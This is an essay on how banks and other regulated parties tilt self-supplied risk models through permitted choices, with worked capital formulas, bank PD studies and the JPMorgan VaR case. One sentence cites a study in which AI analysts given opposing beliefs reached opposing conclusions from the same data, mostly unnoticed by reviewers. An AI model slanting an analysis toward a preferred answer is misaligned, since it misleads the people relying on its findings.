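# Gaming risk models through permitted assumptions rather than falsified data

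## How a model can be tilted without false data

Many rules use a calculation to set a company's obligations, such as how much capital a bank must hold, how strong an earthquake a reactor must withstand, or how many carbon credits a forest owner may sell. Very often the company does the calculation itself. A self-supplied model is one built or run by the party whose obligations depend on its output.

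A company that wants a favourable result from a risk model can invent data, but it can also use only true data and tilt the result through choices that any modeller has to make, such as which years of data to use or which accidents to consider. A regulator who checks only the data will then find nothing wrong. It is harder to say how often companies do this and how anyone would know.

### Why regulators rely on the companies they regulate

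The regulated party has the data and usually the expertise. Leitner and Yilmaz (2016) give the standard argument for banks in *Regulating a Model*. A bank needs good models of its own loans to run its business, so it may know more about its risks than a supervisor does. Many banks therefore estimate the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. The PD feeds into a risk weight, the factor that scales a loan when the supervisor calculates how much capital the bank must hold against it. This makes capital requirements more sensitive to risk, as Colliard (2019) observes in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, but it also encourages banks to look for a convenient model.

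Leitner and Yilmaz give an example in which a bank that owes its creditors one dollar can invest one dollar in a project that pays back two dollars or nothing. The project's chance of success is 10%, 40%, 40% and 80% in four equally likely states of the world. It is worth more than it costs only in the fourth state, so the regulator wants the bank to invest only then. The shareholders would also like to invest in the second state, because the bank has few other assets in that state and the creditors would bear most of the loss if the project failed.

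Suppose the bank now builds two models. The fine model identifies the state exactly, while the coarse one contains no error but only separates the worst state from the other three. The project makes a small profit on average across those three, so a regulator who sees only the coarse model approves the investment whenever that model rules out the worst state. The bank then consults the fine model in private and invests when the state is the second or the fourth.

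Forcing the bank to reveal everything can discourage it from building the fine model. In this example, shareholders under full monitoring can expect 15 cents if the bank builds the fine model and 18.5 cents if it builds only the coarse one, so it chooses the coarse model and invests in all three of the better states. The project then yields a total gain of 5 cents, compared with 10 cents when the bank keeps the fine model to itself. Leitner and Yilmaz conclude that full monitoring is best when the bank's own gain from information is either very high or very low, and that somewhat less monitoring is better in between. Colliard shows that a national supervisor may also find it optimal to tolerate biased models if it would prefer capital ratios different from those set at the supranational level.

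### Permitted choices and falsification

A permitted choice is a modelling decision that the rules or professional practice leave open, so that several answers are defensible. Falsification means inventing or altering data, or giving a false account of how one obtained a result. Most permitted choices that can tilt a model fall under four heads, here with invented examples:

- The data window, meaning the period or sample of past observations from which the modeller estimates the model. A lender estimates its losses from eight years that happen to contain no recession.
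- The parameter estimate. Published studies put a river's great flood at once in 200 to once in 500 years, and the owner of the dam enters 500.
- The excluded scenario, a possible event that the model leaves out and so treats as having probability zero. A ferry company's evacuation model has no case in which the fire starts on the stairs.
- The simplification. A smelter's model of its own smoke treats the surrounding valley as a plain.

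All four could be innocent. The lender may have no older records, and the valley may make no difference to the smoke.

Whether a modeling choice counts as falsification depends partly on what the company tells the regulator. Suppose a company runs twenty simulations and submits the mildest. If the rules ask for one defensible simulation and the company doesn't say how it chose, the choice is permitted, though not very candid. If the company has said that it submits the run closest to the average, submitting the mildest is falsification, even though every number in the run is genuine. The earthquake simulations for Japan's Hamaoka nuclear plant raise this question.

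### The arithmetic of picking the lowest

The selection effect is the bias that arises when a party computes several defensible results and reports the most convenient. Its size is easy to work out in a simple case. Let the true value of some risk be $\theta$, and let each of $n$ defensible estimates equal the truth plus an error:

$$X_i = \theta + sZ_i$$

Here the $Z_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and $s$ is the standard deviation of an estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, since its error averages zero. The lowest of them is biased:

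$$E[\min X_i] = \theta - s\,m_n, \qquad m_n = n\int z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

Here $m_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ standard normal draws, $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution. The value of $m_n$ is 1.16 for five estimates, 1.87 for twenty and 3.24 for a thousand. Suppose a borrower's true PD is 2% and defensible estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. A bank that computes twenty estimates and reports the lowest will report about 1.44% on average, which is more than a quarter too low.

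The growth is slow because $m_n$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. Five candidates give more than a third of the tilt that a thousand would.

Real estimates are rarely independent, since they mostly draw on the same data and the same textbooks. To allow for this, give every pair of estimates a correlation $\rho$ by splitting the error into a part $W$ that all of them share and a part of their own:

$$X_i = \theta + s\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i\right)$$

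Choosing among the estimates cannot change $W$, which has mean zero, so the expected value of the lowest estimate becomes $\theta - s\sqrt{1-\rho}\,m_n$. The table gives the bias in units of $s$.

| Number of estimates | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.32 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.03 |

A cheat choosing among twenty estimates with a correlation of 0.9 has less room to tilt the result than one choosing among five with a correlation of 0.5. The shared error $W$ may be large enough to make all the estimates wrong, but that is a mistake rather than tilt, because choosing among them doesn't change it. The factor $s\sqrt{1-\rho}$ is the spread among rival estimates of a single case, so a regulator who can obtain such estimates can gauge the room for tilt without knowing the truth.

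Ten yes-or-no decisions give 1,024 possible versions of a model. Suppose each decision moves the result up or down by the same amount $d$, regardless of the others. A modeller who wants a low result and chooses the lower option every time gets a result $10d$ below the average. The standard deviation across all the versions is $\sqrt{10}\,d$, so the result is 3.16 standard deviations below the average. This is the lowest of the 1,024 results, and the modeller can reach it without computing any of the others.

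A reviewer who examines only the submitted estimate will see none of this. The data are real, an honest modeller could have used the method, and a rerun gives the same number. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) makes this last point about p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it reaches statistical significance: a setting that a researcher picked for its answer can still look reproducible. The number may not be unusual either. If the estimates are independent, a single honest estimate would be at least as low as the expected lowest of five about 12% of the time, and at least as low as the expected lowest of twenty about 3% of the time. The reviewer also doesn't know the true value, so cannot measure how far the estimate is from it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), AI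 analysts given opposing beliefs reached divergent, often opposing, conclusions from the same data. For 31 of the 40 analyses that experts judged, most of the reviewers saw no major error.

### How much room there is in practice

The best evidence on the value of $s$ in the formula comes from academic research. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, call the open decisions in a study "researcher degrees of freedom": whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, which measures to combine, which control variables to add. They looked at how about 30 articles in one journal treated implausibly fast reaction times. Some authors dropped the fastest 2.5%, while others dropped times under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these cut-offs is necessarily wrong, so an author can justify any of them.

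"False-Positive Psychology" describes an experiment in which 20 undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. The researchers reported that the Beatles group were nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth. The participants were real, the statistical test was standard, and the result passed the usual threshold for significance. The researchers got this result by exploiting choices in how they collected and analyzed the data, which they had not disclosed when they reported it.

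They then measured the effect by simulation. When no effect exists, a test at the usual 5% level should produce a false positive one time in twenty. In 15,000 simulated samples of pure noise, the freedom to choose between two outcome measures or their average raised that rate to 9.5%. Adding ten observations per group when the first test failed gave 7.7%, optional use of gender as a control gave 11.7%, and the option to drop one of three experimental conditions gave 12.6%. A researcher who used all four options, which most readers would overlook, would find a false effect 60.7% of the time, about the same rate as from eighteen independent tests.

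The simulated researcher is always looking for a result, but results can also vary widely when nobody needs a particular answer. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records, covering 146,028 pairs of football players and referees, and asked whether referees are more likely to show red cards to players with dark skin. The teams' estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise, nor the ratings they gave each other's methods accounted for the spread.

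The red-card study is a single example and may not be typical. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed its data and questioned the bleak lesson that many had drawn from it. Its organisers may also have picked a question with unusually many open decisions. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, address this second concern by taking a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and having 457 analysts carry out 504 new analyses of the original data. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one, and 57% were within 0.2. The conclusions were more consistent with the originals: 74% agreed, 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Self-rated expertise made no visible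 difference, though experiments proved more robust than observational studies. Regulatory risk models, which mostly rest on records of past events, look more like observational studies.

The published effects averaged 0.73 standard deviations and the new ones 0.49, as one would expect if the original researchers tended to report the larger of several defensible answers. Aczel and colleagues note that the new analysts may equally have leaned towards smaller ones. They also list ambiguity in the research question among the sources of variation. A regulator has some control over this ambiguity, since a rule can specify exactly which quantity to estimate.

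The spread in estimates gives a company that wants a low number many honest-looking ones to choose from. It also means that if a company's figure is lower than an independent expert's, the difference alone is weak evidence of gaming.

### Four explanations of a convenient result

When a model's owner supplies it and its result favors the owner but later proves wrong, the owner may have deliberately computed several results and reported the most favorable one. The clearest academic case of such a search is Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University. Thomas and colleagues recount that investigations found the laboratory had frequently sliced and reanalyzed data repeatedly until significant effects appeared. Journals retracted eighteen of the laboratory's papers.

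A modeller can also tilt a model unintentionally, through motivated judgement. Faced with an ambiguous decision and wanting a certain outcome, the modeller sincerely comes to think that the convenient option is the right one. Simmons and colleagues believe that most exploitation of researcher degrees of freedom happens this way. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which people's judgements shifted towards the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public statements, so they apparently believed what they said.

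Evidence from working researchers is weaker. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, compared the estimates of 71 teams with the researchers' previously stated views on immigration and reported that the two were correlated. Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, traced the correlation to a coding error that had in effect removed 80 data points that contradicted it, all from four teams.

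The third possibility is honest error, because people can repeatedly err in the convenient direction without meaning to deceive. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, describe the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take even when one knows that similar tasks ran late. Psychology students close to finishing a thesis took an average of 22 days longer than they had predicted, though they had no regulator to satisfy.

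The last explanation is selection of who takes part. Even if forecasts are unbiased across all candidate projects, those for approved projects are too optimistic on average, because optimistic forecasts make approval more likely. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) raises this explanation in response to Flyvbjerg and others, who had interpreted persistent cost overruns as a sign of deception. In its model, a project has a true payoff $X$ and a predicted payoff $Y$, with $E[Y-X]=0$ over all candidates, and a higher prediction makes approval more likely. Among approved projects, the expected error $E[Y-X]$ is then always positive, and it grows as the threshold for approval rises. The arithmetic is the same as for picking the lowest of $n$ estimates, but here the approval procedure makes the selection and no forecaster has to tilt anything. The same effect applies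 to any voluntary scheme, since those whom the model happens to overrate have the most reason to join. Eliasson and Fosgerau say there is substantial evidence that deception occurs, but that the overruns alone cannot prove it.

These explanations lead to different expectations about what else one would find.

| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Deliberate search | Discarded results on file; choices that postdate the results; a different estimate for the party's own use |
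| Motivated judgement | A tilt that grows with the party's gain, with no discarded results, and a party that acts on its own number |
| Honest error | The same error in the work of modellers with nothing at stake; no link to the party's gain |
| Selection of who takes part | No average error once the rejected and absent candidates are counted; a larger error where entry is more competitive |

The easiest test for outsiders to run is whether parties understate risk more when they gain more by it. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, found this pattern among German banks. Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026), in *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, found that banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods for estimating trading losses, and that banks with a less conservative simulation method reported lower market risk while their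 actual risk was higher. Such patterns are hard to explain as honest error. Selection can sometimes produce similar patterns, because the parties with the most to gain are also the keenest to enter. The test is therefore strongest where everyone has to take part or where outsiders can follow the same party before and after its incentive changes.

Data on rejected projects would show whether selection explains the overestimates, but such data seldom exist. Eliasson and Fosgerau propose a test that uses only approved projects. If forecast errors add to the true payoff, selection makes the overestimate shrink as the true payoff rises, because a poor project needs a larger error in its favor to be approved than a good one does. If there were no selection and a forecaster inflated every prediction by the same amount, the overestimate would not shrink in this way.

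None of these statistical tests can distinguish deliberate search from motivated judgement. Both increase as the party has more to gain, and the ten yes-or-no decisions above show that they can produce the same number. A party that submits one estimate and runs its business on another reveals that it is cheating deliberately, but using the same estimate for both doesn't prove otherwise, since a deliberate cheat may be careful. The remaining evidence is in the dated drafts, emails and run logs that record how the work was done, all of which the regulated party holds.

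## Banks' estimates of the chance that borrowers default

Several banks often lend to the same company, and each has to estimate how likely that company is to default. Central banks keep records of these estimates. Researchers with access to them can compare different banks' estimates for the same company and check whether it later defaulted. They have used the German and US records to test whether banks report less risk when doing so lets them hold less capital.

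### From a PD to a capital requirement

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed its first common capital rules, known as Basel I, in 1988. They gave loans to companies a risk weight of 100%, regardless of the company's financial health. The bank had to hold capital worth 8% of the weighted amount, or €800,000 against a loan of €10 million. Riskier companies pay more interest, but lending to them required no more capital, so banks had a reason to prefer them.

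Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, kept a very similar rule, called the "standard approach", and offered the internal ratings-based approach as an alternative. A bank using the internal ratings-based approach starts by estimating the borrower's probability of default (PD). A typical model relates past defaults to figures in company accounts, such as debt and cash flow, and may also include a judgement of the quality of the management. A loan officer who finds the estimate unreasonable can override it, although frequent overrides may prompt the banking supervisor to ask for a better model.

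The requirement also depends on the loss given default (LGD), which is the share of the debt that the bank would lose after a default, on the exposure, which is the amount the borrower would owe at that point, and on the loan's maturity $M$ in years. In the foundation version of the approach the bank estimates only the PD, and the rules supply standard values for the rest. In the advanced version the bank estimates all of them. A fixed formula then gives $K$, the capital that the bank must hold for each euro of exposure to a large company:

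$$K = \text{LGD}\left[\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{PD})+\sqrt{R}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}}\right)-\text{PD}\right]\times\frac{1+(M-2.5)\,b}{1-1.5\,b}$$

$$R = 0.12\,w + 0.24\,(1-w), \qquad w=\frac{1-e^{-50\,\text{PD}}}{1-e^{-50}}, \qquad b=(0.11852-0.05478\ln \text{PD})^2$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. The formula assumes that each borrower's finances depend on both the general economy and the borrower's own luck, and $R$ sets how much the economy matters. The term starting with $\Phi$ is the default rate among such borrowers in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. Subtracting the PD removes the losses of an average year, which the bank should cover from its income and provisions. The last fraction adjusts for maturity. Multiplying $K$ by 12.5, the inverse of 8%, converts it into a risk weight.

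Take a €10 million loan with an LGD of 45%, a maturity of 2.5 years and a PD of 1%. Then $R$ is 0.193 and the bad-year default rate is 14.0%. Subtracting 1% and multiplying by 45% leaves 5.86%, and the maturity adjustment of 1.26 raises this to 7.39%. The risk weight is 92.3% and the bank must hold €739,000. If the bank puts the PD at 0.5% instead, the risk weight falls to 69.6% and the capital to €557,000, about a quarter less. (Basel II also multiplied the total by 1.06, which leaves the proportions unchanged.)

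| PD | Default rate in the bad year | Risk weight | Capital for a €10 million loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.4% | 29.7% | €237,000 |
| 0.5% | 9.8% | 69.6% | €557,000 |
| 1% | 14.0% | 92.3% | €739,000 |
| 2.5% | 20.9% | 122.2% | €977,000 |
| 3% | 22.5% | 128.4% | €1,028,000 |

The risk weight rises steeply with PD for safe borrowers and more slowly for risky ones. Cutting a PD from 1% to 0.5% lowers the risk weight by 23 percentage points, while cutting it from 3% to 2.5% lowers it by only 6.

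### What a data window does to the PD

Basel II asks for a long-run average of yearly default rates, drawn from at least five years of data, and for a longer record where the bank has one that is relevant. Somebody has to decide what is relevant. Suppose a lender has these default rates for ten years, with a crisis in years four and five:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
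| Defaults | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The average over all ten years is 1%. The lender might argue that it tightened its standards after the crisis, so only the last five years describe the loans it makes now. It might also keep the whole record but argue that such a crisis comes once in twenty years, so two bad years in ten are too many. If its current computer records begin in year four, those records cover the whole crisis but little of the calm period before it.

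| Window | PD | Risk weight | Capital for a €10 million loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five years | 0.50% | 69.6% | €557,000 |
| Ten years, crisis counted as once in twenty | 0.75% | 82.8% | €662,000 |
| All ten years | 1.00% | 92.3% | €739,000 |
| Last seven years | 1.21% | 98.7% | €790,000 |

The highest estimate of the probability of default (PD) is more than twice the lowest, although the lender has recorded every default correctly. To choose between the estimates, a supervisor would have to know whether the standards really changed and how often crises occur. Ten years of data can't establish the frequency of crises.

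### German loans under two sets of rules

Of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied, 45 chose the internal ratings-based approach. They were the largest and made about half of the loans. Each bank had to move its loans to this approach portfolio by portfolio, over up to five years, under a plan agreed with the supervisor. A portfolio might be all of a bank's loans to mid-sized firms. The bank could move a portfolio only after it had used the model for that portfolio for at least three years and the supervisor had approved the model. It could not pick out individual loans to move, or move a portfolio back.

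For several years, the same bank reported PDs for two groups of loans, but only the PDs of the transferred loans affected its capital. Behn and colleagues took the PDs from the German central bank's register of exposures of €1.5 million or more, and checked whether each loan was in default at any point in the following four quarters.

| Year | Internal ratings: reported PD | Internal ratings: defaulted | Standard approach: reported PD | Standard approach: defaulted |
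|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

Banks' estimates of the probability of default (PD) were too low in every year for loans whose capital requirements depended on them. Behn and colleagues put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage point in a 2015 draft. The abstract of their 2022 article no longer includes this range. In the final manuscript, the shortfall averages 0.83 points and ranges from 0.3 to 1.5 by year.

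Comparing internal-ratings PDs with actual defaults is a better guide to how much capital was missing than comparing them with the PDs of standard-approach loans, because the standard-approach PDs were too high. In 2008 nearly all of the difference in error between the two groups came from internal-ratings PDs that were too low, but in 2010 about three-quarters of it came from standard-approach PDs that were too high.

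The groups might also contain different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues looked at firms that had loans from two of these banks in the same year, one under each set of rules. Both banks were estimating the same firm's PD, and the estimate was 22 to 29% lower where it counted towards capital. The 22% figure also accounts for each bank's general optimism or pessimism in that year. Correcting an error of this size at the median PD of 0.38% would raise the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

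### Whether the error follows the incentive

The same borrower's PD also varied with the bank's need for capital. Among internal-ratings loans to the same firm in the same year, each extra percentage point on a bank's capital ratio was associated with a PD about 2% higher. Banks that earned more of their income outside lending, and so had less to gain from a low PD, also reported higher PDs. Bigger banks reported slightly higher PDs than smaller banks in the group, even though they can afford more experts to work on their risk weights.

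The shortfall was proportionally greatest for the safest-looking loans, where the curve is steepest. Behn and colleagues sorted the internal-ratings loans into four equal groups by reported PD. In the lowest group, the average PD was 0.06%, but the default rate was 0.53%. The banks needed €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending in this group, but would have needed €6.10 based on the actual default rate. Across all four groups, the shortfall was €34.7 billion, equal to 76% of the capital the banks had to hold against the unsecured part of these loans. The lowest group accounted for €24.4 billion of the shortfall.

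Sorting loans by reported PD would produce some of this pattern even if every bank were honest, because the lowest group collects the loans whose PDs happened to be too low. For the same reason, PDs in the highest group should be too high, but those loans defaulted 1.2 times as often as their reported PDs implied. Random error therefore can't explain the whole shortfall, though it may explain a good part of the €24.4 billion.

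When a portfolio moved to the new approach, the PDs of existing loans did not drop noticeably, and a general drop would have drawn the supervisor's attention. The error arose in new lending. Behn and colleagues compared loans made in the first twelve months of Basel II with loans made in the twelve months before. PDs for the newer loans underestimated defaults by 0.8 percentage points more than PDs for the older loans in 2009, and by about 1 point more in 2010. Standard-approach loans from the same two years showed no such difference.

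A bank needs permission to change an approved model, but its own staff supply the inputs. These include soft information, such as a loan officer's opinion of a borrower's managers. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to record unfavourable soft information once doing so raised their capital requirements. The same model would then estimate lower probabilities of default for new borrowers, and a supervisor who examined its equations would find them unchanged.

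Banks with more discretion showed a wider gap between requirements and losses. Loans under the advanced version tended to have lower risk weights than those under the foundation version, but higher losses and interest rates. Their PDs were not consistently less accurate, and from 2010 to 2012 the PD error was larger under the foundation version, where the PD was the only number the bank could influence. A bank using the advanced version could instead lower its LGD, which a supervisor may find harder to check. This is a comparison of averages, and Behn and colleagues had too little data to repeat it with full controls for bank and borrower.

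### American banks that share a loan

Several banks fund a syndicated loan together, so their estimates concern the same contract as well as the same borrower. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used reports that 15 banks made to American supervisors on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. They measured how far each bank's estimated probability of default (PD) was from the median PD reported for the same loan in the same quarter.

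One bank's PDs were on average 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it. On a €10 million loan with a median PD of 1% and the terms of the worked example, the first bank would need €662,000 of capital and the second €875,000.

Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities of default (PDs). A Tier 1 ratio (core capital divided by risk-weighted assets) one percentage point lower was associated with a PD about 0.07 percentage points lower. When Plosser and Santos weighted the loans by the amounts borrowers had drawn, the PD gap between banks with low and high capital reached about 1 percentage point, which could change the risk-weighted amount of a typical loan by as much as 33%. These figures come from the 2014 draft. In *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) again found lower estimates at banks with less capital, and a stronger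 link for large, risky and opaque loans.

Unlike the German study, this one did not compare PDs with defaults, so a bank with PDs below the median could be the only one that is right. Some of the banks were also in a trial period, when their own PDs did not yet determine their capital requirements. These banks had reason to prepare favourable models for later, but the incentive was less direct than in Germany.

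Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large American banks' estimates for shared loans. The PDs differed widely, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. Most of the differences look like honest disagreement about particular borrowers, with a bank higher than its peers on some loans and lower on others. Plosser and Santos also cite work from 2002 and 2006 showing that banks rated the same borrowers inconsistently before Basel II gave them a reason to lower their estimates. The 15-bank study adds the link with capital, which is compatible with Firestone and Rezende's result because the few banks with systematically low estimates could be the ones short of capital.

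The two main studies draw opposite predictions from the shape of the risk-weight curve. Behn and colleagues expected and found more tilt on safe loans, where a small cut in the PD saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos expected and found a stronger link with capital for risky loans, where a bank needs a larger cut in the PD to save the same amount. Both results can be true because the German study measures the tilt mainly as a proportion of the PD and the American one measures it in percentage points. A 10% cut to a PD of 5% is larger in points than a 30% cut to a PD of 0.4%. But if either pattern counts as a sign of gaming, neither is strong evidence for it. The comparison of one borrower under two sets of rules does not have this weakness.

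### Other explanations

Honest error does not fully explain why the German banks' PDs for internal-ratings loans were too low. Models built on data from good years will underestimate defaults in a bad one, and the German data begin in 2008, but this error should also have made the same banks' PDs for standard-approach loans too low. Those PDs were about right in 2008 and too high afterwards. The internal-ratings PDs also stayed too low after 2009, when the economy was recovering.

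Banks and supervisors first moved the portfolios with the best data and the most reliable models. Behn and colleagues confirm that the models for transferred loans were better at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not, so their PDs should be more accurate. A bank could instead have pushed for early approval of its overly optimistic models, but then the error should be as large for loans made before the reform as for loans made after it.

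The American pattern might reflect attitudes to risk, since a confident bank may hold little capital and sincerely see little danger in its borrowers. Plosser and Santos therefore compared each bank with itself over time, and found that its PDs fell relative to other banks' when its capital ratio fell. A bank's attitude to risk is unlikely to change that quickly. They also considered whether banks with little capital are simply choosier and join only the loans that look safe to them. The link between low capital and low PDs remained when they allowed for the share of loans in which each bank took part. It was stronger among lead banks on newly arranged loans, where lead banks are less free to pick because they have fees and a client relationship to consider. When Plosser and Santos measured capital as the distance from what a bank of that type would normally hold, the link was statistically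 significant for foreign banks but not for American banks alone.

The winner's curse is the hardest alternative explanation to dismiss, and Behn and colleagues raise it themselves. Suppose five banks honestly estimate a firm's PD. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the best terms and wins the loan. The PD in the register is then the lowest of the five, which is too low on average. This would explain why the error lay in new loans. It also fits another finding, that banks using internal ratings expanded their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, especially to firms with low PDs. The lack of error in new standard-approach loans is consistent with the winner's curse too, because a low PD gives a bank no cost advantage on those loans.

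The winner's curse implies that the optimistic bank charges less, but the German banks charged 1 to 2 percentage points more interest on internal-ratings loans than on standard-approach loans to the same firm in the same year. The banks seem to have known about risks that they did not report. In the American data, Plosser and Santos had enough newly arranged loans to study pricing at eight banks. Those with less capital charged more interest for each point of reported PD, and their PDs explained less of the variation in their rates. Their rates apparently reflected information that their PDs left out.

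The interest-rate evidence is the best evidence of intent in either study, but it rests on the least data. The German estimate comes from only 1,677 observations, and Behn and colleagues had to work out the rates from repayment patterns and company accounts because the register does not record them. Interest rates also depend on things other than the chance of default, such as market power. In their 2015 draft, Behn and colleagues note that banks first moved the portfolios in which they were most active, and may have been able to overcharge there. They respond that the understatement was greater for low-PD firms even within a bank's internal-ratings loans. This helps show that market power did not cause the low PDs, but it doesn't explain the high interest rates.

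Even if the rates do reflect risk, a loan officer may base a rate on something that never enters the model, without anyone deciding to mislead the supervisor. Behn and colleagues consider a similar explanation, that rigid rules stopped banks from correcting their models. They reply that the mismatch was worse under the advanced version, where banks had more freedom. Together, the results make it unlikely that honest error explains the whole German shortfall, but they don't show how much of the rest was deliberate and how much came from motivated judgement or the winner's curse.

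Behn and colleagues say they are not suggesting outright fraud. Neither study examined the models themselves, so neither can show that a bank chose its data window to get the estimate it wanted. Leaving out an officer's poor opinion of a firm's managers may be a permitted choice or falsification, depending on the rules and on what the bank has told its supervisor, and the register looks the same in either case.

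## Replacing a bank model when its answer becomes inconvenient

The German banks needed permission to change an approved PD model, and the error in their estimates seems to have come from the inputs. A bank can also get permission to replace the model. Banks routinely replace outdated models, and they usually decide when to propose new ones. If a bank proposes a new model only when the old one shows more risk than it wants to report, it will report too little risk on average, even if every new model is sound. JPMorgan Chase changed a model in this way in January 2012, and later investigations made public the kind of dated emails that the German and American loan studies lacked.

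### JPMorgan's risk limit

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio in ordinary markets should exceed on only a small share of days, usually 5% or 1%. If a portfolio's 95% VaR is $100 million, the portfolio should lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty. JPMorgan set limits on VaR, and a unit that went over its limit had to reduce its positions or obtain an exception.

The bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested spare deposits, partly in credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the creditworthiness of other companies. Senator Carl Levin, who led the US Senate's investigation, wrote to bank regulators that in late 2011 senior managers had told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, and with them the bank's capital requirement (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules*, 2013). The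 traders estimated that selling enough derivatives would cost $400 million to $516 million. They instead bought other derivatives that were supposed to offset the first ones, and the portfolio's face value grew from about $51 billion to about $157 billion between January and March 2012.

The purchases raised VaR. In mid-January the CIO exceeded its VaR limit for four days in a row and pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. The bank temporarily raised that limit to $140 million. Meanwhile, the CIO had a new VaR model awaiting approval. Emails listed in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) show CIO staff urging one another to keep up the pressure on the reviewers. One email estimated that the new model would put the CIO's VaR for 26 January at about $76 million, compared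 with the reported figure of over $115 million. The writer expected final approval on Monday and added that "limit issues should therefore cease".

The bank adopted the model that Monday, 30 January, and the CIO's reported VaR fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million. The portfolio kept growing until the head of the CIO stopped the trading on 23 March. In April the bank published an average VaR of $67 million for the CIO in the first quarter. In May it went back to the old model after finding errors in the new one, and corrected the figure to $129 million. By December the portfolio had lost more than $6.2 billion.

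### What was permitted and what was wrong

The new model used full revaluation, recalculating the price of each position for each past market movement. Simpler models estimate the change in price from a few sensitivities. Full revaluation is defensible, and often better for complicated derivatives. The CIO was also free to propose the model in January.

Separately, the bank's task force later found that staff had run the model by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets, as New Statesman reported. One formula contained a mistake that lowered VaR, which Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) also notes. To measure how much a rate had moved, the modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the formula divided it by their sum, which halved every result. If a rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, dividing the 0.1-point change by the average, 1.05%, gives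 a movement of 9.5%, while dividing it by the sum, 2.1%, gives 4.8%.

A mistake of this size could account for most of the fall in VaR, which would mean the permitted choice of method contributed little. The task force said only that the error had probably halved the measured volatility, and there were other errors, so nobody can say exactly how much of the fall came from the method and how much from mistakes. The JPMorgan case is therefore weaker evidence of tilting a model through permitted choices than its reputation suggests.

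The formula error survived partly because its result was welcome. If it had doubled VaR, the CIO would have had good reason to check the spreadsheets that week. People who check bad surprises more carefully than good ones will leave mostly favourable errors in their models, even if they never introduce any deliberately.

The Comprehensive Risk Measure estimated, with 99% confidence, how much a portfolio could lose over a year of severe market stress. At the end of February it rose to $6.3 billion for the CIO, more than four times its level seven weeks earlier. A senior risk manager in the CIO called the result "garbage". After the losses he told the Senate that it had been accurate, and Levin's letter treats it as a success for the bank's modelling. The result was close to the final loss partly by luck, since the traders bought much more in March and credit markets in 2012 were fairly calm,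 not under the severe stress the measure assumed. It was still a good reason to review the portfolio.

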